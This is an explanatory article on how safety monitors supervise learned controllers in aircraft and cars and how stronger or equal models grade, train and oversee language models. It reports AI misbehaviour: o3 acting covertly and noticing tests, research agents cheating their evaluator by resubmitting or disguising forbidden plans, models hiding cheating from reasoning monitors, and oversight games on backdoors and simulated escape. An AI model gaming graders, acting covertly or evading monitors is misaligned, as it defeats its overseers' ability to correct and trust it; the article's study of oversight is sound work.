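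The most familiar safety monitor in service, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on US Air Force F-16s, supervises human pilots. In use since 2014, it continuously predicts a recovery in which the aircraft rolls upright and pulls up hard. When that recovery is about to bring the aircraft too close to the ground, the system carries it out and then returns control to the pilot. This shows that a simple monitor can overrule a highly skilled operator at the right moment, though pilots don't make the unusual errors that trained networks do.

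A person often serves as the backup in flight tests of learned controllers. Nagarajan and colleagues describe an experimental aircraft, flown over two decades, whose neural network learned how the real aircraft differed from the designers' model while a safety pilot stood by. In July 2026, an AI agent flew a modified F-16 at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. Smith (2026), in *AI Agent Flies Modified F-16 in DARPA, Air Force VENOM Test*, reports that a test pilot stayed in the cockpit and could take control with a switch. Taylor (2026), in *AI-controlled F-16 begins autonomous flight testing for DARPA*, says the programme will later test several agents in flight.

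A human backup can notice problems that no formula covers, but needs more time. If the delay in the car example were two seconds instead of half a second, the car would need 80 metres instead of 50. Flights with a safety pilot are useful tests of the learner, but they are weak evidence that an automatic monitor could replace the pilot.

### What regulators accept

Regulators still limit learned components to less critical functions. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer report in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) will at first reject applications with learned items at levels A or B, the two most critical. The agency also requires engineers to train the network on labelled examples before it enters service. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) agreed with Collins Aerospace on how to certify a small neural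 network that recommends cruising altitudes. That network is at level D, and the pilot decides whether to follow its recommendations.

Both agencies support work on a joint standard, ED-324/ARP6983, whose first version will cover only levels C and D. SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), which are writing the standard, aimed to publish it in June 2026, but EUROCAE has since listed a target of 31 December. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that the FAA thinks the draft puts too much weight on how developers build a network and too little on testing the finished one.

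In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed concept paper that extends its guidance to more autonomous systems, including reinforcement learning and operations where no person may be present. An EASA paper for a September 2026 conference says that a software tool may not need its own approval if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but does need it if a safety-related activity relies on the output unchecked. This rule covers tools used by aviation organisations, so it doesn't settle how much credit a learned autopilot should get for having a monitor. ASTM's approach would give it a great deal of credit, while EASA's early limits suggest more caution.

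### Verifying the network itself

A learned component small enough to analyse may need less supervision. The best-known case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers computed a table of scores, over 2 gigabytes in size, for five possible instructions in each situation: no turn, or a weak or strong turn left or right. Researchers then trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in under 3 megabytes.

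Katz, Barrett, Dill and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, checked properties of these networks for whole ranges of inputs. Each network has 300 internal units that either pass on a positive number or output zero. Once we fix which units output zero, the network is linear and standard methods can check it. There are 2³⁰⁰ such patterns, too many to check separately, so Reluplex handles a unit's two cases separately only when necessary. It proved, for example, that 42 networks never recommend "no turn" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, within specified ranges of distance and speed. It also found an input for which one network violated a different property.

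The proofs concern single recommendations. They don't show that a whole encounter ends safely, which also depends on how both aircraft move and how promptly they follow instructions. The proofs were possible partly because the network's inputs are five numbers with clear meanings, such as the distance to the other aircraft and its direction. To prove similar properties of a network that takes camera images, an engineer would have to define the set of all images that show an approaching aircraft, and nobody knows how to do this exactly.

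### Takeovers that come too early or too late

A monitor's model can underestimate or overestimate how hard a car can brake. Suppose the monitor assumes that the car brakes at 5 m/s² and takes over 50 metres from an obstacle. On a dry road, where the car can brake at 8 m/s², it needs only 35 metres to stop, so the monitor takes over sooner than necessary. On ice, where the car can brake at only 2 m/s², it needs 110 metres and hits the obstacle at about 15 m/s.

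A monitor that always assumed ice would be safe, but it would make the car brake for obstacles more than 100 metres away even on a dry road. Measuring the road surface better reduces both unnecessary braking and late braking, whereas moving the threshold reduces one but increases the other.

Assumptions about other people matter even more. If the car follows another at 20 m/s and treats it as a stationary obstacle, it must stay 50 metres behind. If it assumes both cars brake equally hard, a gap of 10 metres is enough to cover the delay. If it assumes the car in front can brake at 8 m/s², that car stops in 25 metres, so the follower needs a gap of 25 metres. Pedestrians are even harder to guard against, because a person standing a metre from the lane can step into it within a second and the car takes 4.5 seconds to stop. A monitor that allowed for this every time would make driving at this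 speed impossible on most city streets. A practical monitor has to assume that people usually stay on the pavement, so its guarantee covers only those who stay there.

Needless takeovers can be dangerous, because sudden braking may cause a rear-end collision. They also lead operators to weaken or disable the monitor. The designers of the F-16 system therefore gave "do not impede" the pilot a higher priority than avoiding collisions.

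### When the learner supplies the monitor's evidence

All these calculations assume that the monitor has the right distance. If a sensor's error never exceeds 4 metres, the monitor can subtract 4 metres from every reading and remain sound. Learned perception has no guaranteed limit on its error. A network that fails to recognise a person in an unusual costume reports an empty road, which is an error of unlimited size. In the terms used earlier, the learner has altered the checker's evidence, so the monitor correctly applies its rule to false data and lets the car continue.

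Checking many pictures helps less when the same thing could cause the network to fail in each one. A car at 20 m/s takes 2.5 seconds to go from 100 metres to 50 metres from a person, and a camera taking ten pictures a second records 25 in that time. If a network missed people in 1% of pictures at random, it would almost never miss all 25. But the costume is the same in every picture, so a network that misses the person once may well miss them every time.

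A sound braking rule can fail when the system misperceives what is ahead, as a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, showed in March 2018. An Uber test car travelling at almost exactly 20 m/s hit Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across the road. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report, the system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, then classified her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the system stopped using her earlier movement to predict her path.

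With the braking figures used above, a monitor would have had to take over about 2.5 seconds before the impact. At that moment, the system predicted that she would stay in the next lane, so a monitor that relied on this prediction would not have braked. The system detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking to avoid reacting to false alarms.

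Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while the test system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with the braking switched on. The car avoided the pedestrian in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three. These are the manufacturer's simulations, but they support the case for giving the monitor its own sensors and its own way of interpreting them.

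ASTM's architecture addresses the problem by preventing its assured parts from using unassured data directly. An "input manager" first checks the data for consistency, for example by comparing a camera's estimate of distance with a radar reading. When Nagarajan and colleagues wrote, the working group was still discussing whether the learner's own output should go through this check before reaching the monitor. The check can catch a wrong distance when there is a second measurement, but if only the camera can detect the object, there is nothing to compare its data with.

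Retraining makes it riskier for the monitor and controller to share a perception network. If training penalises every takeover and also adjusts that network, the system can avoid the penalty by failing to detect an obstacle. Engineers can remove this incentive by training the monitor's perception separately and keeping it fixed while the controller learns.

### Tasks that suit a safety monitor

A safety monitor works best when a safe fallback exists, a simple model predicts whether the vehicle can reach it, and the monitor's measurements don't come from the learned controller. Tasks differ greatly in how far they meet these conditions.

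| Task | Fallback | What the monitor has to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a cargo drone inside a permitted area | End the flight | The drone's own position |
| Keep an aircraft clear of the ground | Roll upright and climb | Position and motion, compared with a terrain map |
| Avoid another aircraft | Turn away | The other aircraft's position and motion |
| Drive through a city | Brake | Everyone nearby and where they may go |

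The German Aerospace Center's ALAADy project studied how to keep a cargo aircraft within a permitted area over unpopulated land. If the aircraft leaves that area, the monitor ends the flight before the aircraft can reach a populated area. Conventional navigation equipment can supply the aircraft's position, so the monitor doesn't need to interpret images. Ground avoidance is similar because terrain is fixed.

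In city driving, both the measurements and the predictions are difficult, and the fallback isn't always safe. A car that stops on a railway crossing may be in more danger than one that keeps going. An airliner can't stop in midair, so its backup has to keep flying until a pilot or an automatic system can land the plane. Where no fallback works, engineers can keep the vehicle out of the situation, for example by having the monitor keep the car from entering the crossing until the road beyond it is clear.

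## Stronger models supervising weaker language models

Developers who train a language model on medical questions often use another language model as the supervisor, because no formula can separate good answers from bad ones the way a formula can detect that a car is too close to an obstacle. The developers write principles, have the supervising model grade the learner's answers against them, and use the grades to train the learner.

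Suppose a small model tends to agree with users who are wrong. Its developers write the principle "Prefer the answer that corrects a false belief". A user remarks that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, and the small model writes two answers. Answer A agrees, and answer B explains that the wall isn't visible from there. A stronger model reads the principle, the remark and both answers, and gives a probability of 80% that B is better. Many thousands of such judgments train a preference model, a network that gives each answer a score *r* so that

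probability that B is better = 1 / (1 + e^(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

The formula gives 80% when B scores about 1.39 (ln 4) more than A. Reinforcement learning then makes the small model more likely to give high-scoring answers. If the stronger model had preferred A, the same steps would have taught the small model to flatter.

### Constitutional training

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic described this procedure in *Constitutional AI* (2022). In the first stage, a model answered harmful requests, criticised each answer using a principle drawn at random from a short list, and rewrote it. The team then trained the model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, a language model compared pairs of answers, as in the example above. People still compared answers for helpfulness.

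When the grading model reasoned step by step before choosing, its probabilities came out close to 0% or 100%. Limiting them to between 40% and 60% gave better results. A 99% judgment sets a target score difference of about 4.6, compared with about 0.4 for a 60% judgment, so the limit reduces the damage from a confident mistake.

The grader in that work was about as large as the models it trained. Its advantage was that it was given the principle and only had to compare two finished answers.

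The principles have since grown into a long document. Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that the January 2026 version moves from rigid rules towards reasoning from principles, but keeps some hard constraints, such as a ban on helping with biological weapons. Training on a prohibition only makes violations less likely, so these constraints are weaker than the binding rules described earlier, such as the one in AlphaProof's environment that rejects every tactic relying on Lean's "sorry" placeholder.

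Anthropic says that Claude uses the constitution to write training conversations, produce answers that fit it, and rank possible responses. Anthropic can then use these results to train future versions of Claude. In that case, an existing model supervises its successor, which the company usually hopes will be more capable. A stronger model clearly supervises a weaker one only when the same methods train a smaller model.

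### Deliberative alignment

OpenAI's method, which Guan and colleagues presented in *Deliberative Alignment* (2024), teaches a model to reason about a written safety policy before it answers:

1. Developers put the relevant part of the policy in the prompt of a reasoning model. The model writes out how the policy applies to a request, then answers.
2. A grader that also has the policy reads the reasoning and the answer, and discards poor examples.
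3. Developers remove the policy from the prompts and train the model on the remaining examples, so that it learns to recall the policy unaided.
4. In reinforcement learning, the model answers new requests without the policy. The grader still has the policy, but it scores only the answer and does not see the reasoning.

For example, if a user asks for help with a forged prescription, the model should recall that the policy forbids it, recognise what the request is for, and decline. The grader has more information than the learner here, but it doesn't have to be more skilled.

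In 2025, researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, applied the method with a policy against covert action. After training, OpenAI's o3 acted covertly in 0.4% of test cases, down from 13%. However, the trained model also recognised more often that it was being tested, which the researchers found accounted for part of the improvement. A grader would give the same high score to a model that had accepted the policy and to one that had learned to follow it only when it recognised a test.

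### How far the grades can be trusted

On ordinary questions, strong models agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng et al., 2023) reported that GPT-4 agreed with human experts in 85% of comparisons, excluding ties, and that the experts agreed with each other in 81%. *HealthBench* (Arora et al., OpenAI, 2025) found that GPT-4.1 matched physicians' judgments of whether an answer met a criterion roughly as well as physicians matched each other's.

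Agreement is much lower when judging an answer requires solving the problem. *JudgeBench* (Tan et al., 2024) tests graders on pairs of answers to hard questions, one right and one wrong. GPT-4o did only slightly better than guessing, while the reasoning model o1-preview chose correctly about three times in four. Models from 2026 would find many of these pairs easy, but they probably have the same trouble with questions they can't solve. A stronger grader therefore helps most when the questions are hard for the learner and easy for the grader.

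Graders also favour answers that resemble their own. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng in which a language model acting as a grader recognised its own outputs and scored them above those of other models. Some of this preference may be justified, since a strong model's answers are often better.

The bias can extend to a model's students. *Preference Leakage* (Li et al., 2025) found that graders favoured models trained on data that the grader, or a related model, had written. This matters when one strong model both writes a weaker model's training data and grades the result. Suppose two students are equally good, but the grader prefers its own student in 60% of comparisons. Developers would conclude that this student was about 70 Elo points better, although it had only picked up the grader's style. A grader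 from another model family can reveal this bias, but not errors that both families share.

### What a lead in capability is worth

Engels and colleagues, whose estimates for chains of weaker supervisors appeared at the start, measured how oversight changes with ability. They had language models play games between a Guard, which oversees, and a Houdini, which tries to defeat the oversight. Every model played both roles and received a separate rating for each. The Guard's chance of winning follows from the two ratings:

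*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((Houdini's rating − Guard's rating)/400))

They then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its Elo score on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between models' answers. They expected a rating to stay flat until a model is able to play the game at all, rise in a straight line as it improves, and flatten again once more ability no longer helps. A simple counting game followed this pattern. In the four oversight games, the slopes differed:

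| Game | The Guard has to | Guard's rating as ability rises | Houdini's rating as ability rises | Estimated success, Guard 400 points weaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | find a hidden enemy among the players | rises faster | rises | 13.5% |
| Debate | decide which of two debaters is right | rises | flat | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | spot a hidden fault in a program | nearly flat | rises steeply | 10.0% |
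| Wargames | stop a simulated AI from escaping | rises | mostly flat | 9.4% |

The last column allows for intermediate supervisors where they help. For debate, the estimate levels off near 50% as the gap widens, because a judge who guesses is right half the time. A result of 51.7% is therefore barely better than guessing.

Engels and colleagues leave the case of a Guard stronger than the model it oversees out of their theory of chains, noting that oversight is then "unnecessary". This makes sense if the aim is to obtain a trustworthy model with a certain level of ability, because the Guard already is one. The reasoning doesn't apply to a developer who wants to use the weaker model because it is cheaper to run.

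Their formula can still be applied to that developer's problem. Suppose a game is even between equals, and each point of general ability adds half a point to the Guard's rating. A Guard with a 200-point lead in general ability then wins 64% of the time. If each point adds only a tenth of a point, as might happen where the Guard's curve is nearly flat, it wins 53% of the time. To win 99% of the time, the Guard needs a lead of about 800 rating points. At half a rating point per point of general ability, that is a lead of 1,600 points in general ability, while the models in the study spanned only 274.

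For some tasks, choosing a weaker learner would help more than choosing a stronger supervisor. In Backdoor Code, weaker models often failed to write a backdoor that worked. When their backdoors did work, Guards found them no more easily than those written by stronger models. The game also favoured the Guard from the outset, and even the strongest Houdinis did not clearly win more than half their games against the weakest Guards.

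These figures are a rough guide at best. The researchers ran the games in early 2025, mostly with models from 2024 or earlier. Chatbot Arena partly measures what people like. The Houdinis were also instructed to deceive, unlike a small model in ordinary training, though training can still teach such a model to exploit its grader's mistakes.

### A model that devises corrections for other models

A strong model can also design the training that corrects a weaker one. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) described an agent that does this for failures such as political bias. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reported a larger test at Anthropic, in which agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct small open models with roughly two to seven billion parameters.

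Five agents worked in parallel on each of ten failures, one failure at a time: sycophancy, compliance with disguised harmful requests, obedience to instructions hidden in data, power seeking, deception, unsupported claims, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking, and concealed uncertainty. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method, trained the small model for about half an hour, and received a score from a separate evaluator.

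The score on each benchmark was the share of the remaining gap that the method closed:

(score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

A model whose score rose from 0.4 to 0.7, where 1 is perfect, closed half the gap. The evaluator combined the three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third scored zero, instead of the 60% an arithmetic mean would give. It also rejected methods that clearly made the small model worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

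The agents could not train the small model to imitate Opus or any other stronger model. In 74% of the proposed methods, the training data included the small model's own outputs. The stronger model contributed the training method, so these results provide little evidence about how good its grades would have been.

For all ten failures, the best-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Selected methods kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

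For comparison, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, according to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap, while the human proposals averaged 20%. The agents' lead over the best human proposal was much smaller.

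Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, which makes it look better than it is. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

The paper's other caveats concern what the benchmarks measure. The agents had no metric to optimise for rare or unknown failures. The accepted methods may have damaged untested abilities, and the improvements may not survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks.

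A monitor also confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score, and in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. Only the resubmissions ever worked. The monitor was also Opus 4.8, so it may have missed tricks that the agents would have considered legitimate. A strong supervisor rewarded for its learner's scores has a reason to exploit the scoring, just as the learner does.

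### Graders that do not see the reasoning

A grader could judge an answer better if it also read the learner's reasoning, but then training would reward reasoning that looks good. The experiment by Baker and colleagues showed that a model penalised for revealing its cheating can learn to cheat without mentioning it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, sets out guidelines for reinforcement learning. One of them, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, is to keep a model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders.

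This rule has not always been followed. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that graders saw the reasoning during some of the training of recent OpenAI models. OpenAI investigated and argued that this had not made the reasoning less useful for detecting misbehaviour. The outside reviewer mostly agreed.

A grader that can't see the model's reasoning has less information, so it is more likely to reward an answer that only looks right. Developers can give the reasoning to a separate monitor whose verdicts don't affect the reward. But if they discard every training run that the monitor flags and start again with different settings, they may eventually select a model whose reasoning the monitor can't read.

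### Overseers that can forbid but not permit

Another way to limit a supervisor's errors is to let it make decisions stricter but never more lenient. Blycha and colleagues propose this in their Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), a scheme for AI agents that act for companies and governments. A person writes down in advance what an agent may do, and a checkpoint applies these rules to each action before it happens. The checkpoint can allow the action, deny it or refer it to the person.

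One expected addition is a learned overseer trained on that person's past decisions. It could block an action, narrow the agent's authority or require another approval, but it could not allow anything that the rules deny. If it detected that the person always approved a certain kind of action, it could suggest changing the rules, and the person would decide.

If *F* is the set of actions that the fixed rules allow and *L* the set that the learned overseer allows, the agent can carry out only the actions in both:

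*F* ∩ *L*

Suppose the rules let through 5 of every 100 harmful actions and the overseer misses 20 of every 100. If their errors are independent, 1 in 100 gets through. If the overseer misses everything the rules miss, 5 in 100 get through, the same as without the overseer. The overseer's mistakes can't raise that number, even if it colludes with the agent. To reduce shared errors, the rules can require the overseer to run on a different model from the agent.

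The overseer can still do harm by blocking too much. Blocking a payment may break a contract, so AULA also limits how far the overseer may restrict an agent. The learned overseer is so far only a plan, and the paper lists testing the architecture among its open questions.

*Governed Individuation* (2026) applies a similar restriction to what an agent learns about governing itself. According to the paper, learned principles may influence which actions the agent proposes but can't change its authority or the gate that checks its actions. A badly mistaken principle can make the agent timid, but the chance that the agent exceeds its authority depends only on flaws in the gate and the cryptography that protects it.

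Fixed rules have the drawback that experience can't correct them. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) compares a prohibition with a habit learned from people's reactions. In a situation where people never reward a certain act, the learned probability of the act after *n* experiences is

α / (α + β + *n*)

where α and β describe the agent's initial leanings. If both are 1, the probability is 1% after 98 experiences, and it never reaches zero. A prohibition makes it zero from the start, but the agent will never discover that the prohibition was a mistake.

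Developers could use the same idea in training by multiplying the result of a fixed check, either 0 or 1, by a learned grader's score between 0 and 1. A program that failed its tests would then get a reward of 0, however high the grader's score. This would work well for code, but conversation has few useful fixed checks, so the reward there would still depend almost entirely on the grader.

### No stronger model at the top

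A company's strongest model has no stronger model within the company to supervise it. A new flagship model is usually in this position during training. The models that could do the most harm therefore get the least supervision of this kind.

The supervisor can be equal to the model it supervises, or slightly weaker. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data to correct ten failures in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The two models scored close together, at 156 and 158, on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. In about 60 hours, Sonnet closed 65% of the gap between the early Opus's score and a perfect score on the ten failures. The released Opus, after Anthropic's full training, had closed 72%.

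This result is encouraging, but Sonnet had been optimising scores from the same auditing tool that produced the 65% figure, and the early Opus had already received some alignment training. A supervisor only as capable as the learner can find ordinary mistakes if it has a reference answer, a written policy or more computing time, but it cannot find faults that it shares with the learner and has no reason to look for.

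Where a fixed check exists, it can be the final supervisor, as Lean's kernel is for proofs. Elsewhere the final supervisor has to be a person, and people are easily swayed by a capable model. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, told participants that a model was usually but not always right. In one study, participants researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when they were wrong. In another, reading the model's arguments for both possible answers made people more accurate when the model was wrong, but gave no overall advantage.

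Specialists also miss problems. In its assessment of its models' cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release audits had not led it to expect such severe misalignment. It has since added tests for this behaviour, but still finds it hard to identify the most worrying behaviours before release.

Companies have responded by adding more people and more kinds of checks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes safety reviews at each stage of a model's development, some of which go to an internal advisory group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. In November 2026, OpenAI also signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. A six-person Apollo team is to spend four months inside the company, examining whether models could work covertly against their developers.

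thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that they don't get the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may also ask it to remove confidential evidence from its reports, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable. These assessors are at the top of the hierarchy, but the company they assess controls much of what they can see.
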